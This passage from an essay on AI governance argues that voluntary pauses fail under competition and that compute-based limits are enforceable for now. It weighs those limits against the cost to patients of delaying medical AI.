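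A company that pauses voluntarily loses business to one that doesn't, so a voluntary pause fails for the same reason as the radiology department's rule. A binding limit has to cover every serious competitor, including those in other countries. Governments have one advantage over chess arbiters, because a chess engine can run on a phone, while training the most advanced AI takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. *Human empowerment in an AI society* suggests that AI could help competitors cooperate, through monitoring that preserves privacy and hardware that enforces agreements.

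The advantage may not last. If the cost of training other kinds of AI falls as fast as it did for Go engines, a limit on computing power will become harder to enforce each year unless governments keep lowering it.

Delay would also harm patients. If radiologists in the hypothetical country with ten million scans started working with AI a year later, they would miss 7,000 more cancers. A limit on the largest general-purpose systems could avoid much of this harm by exempting specialised medical programs, although some medical advances may come from the large systems. Slowing development would give societies more time to test who can really overrule a machine and to train people to do so, but it wouldn't make them do either.
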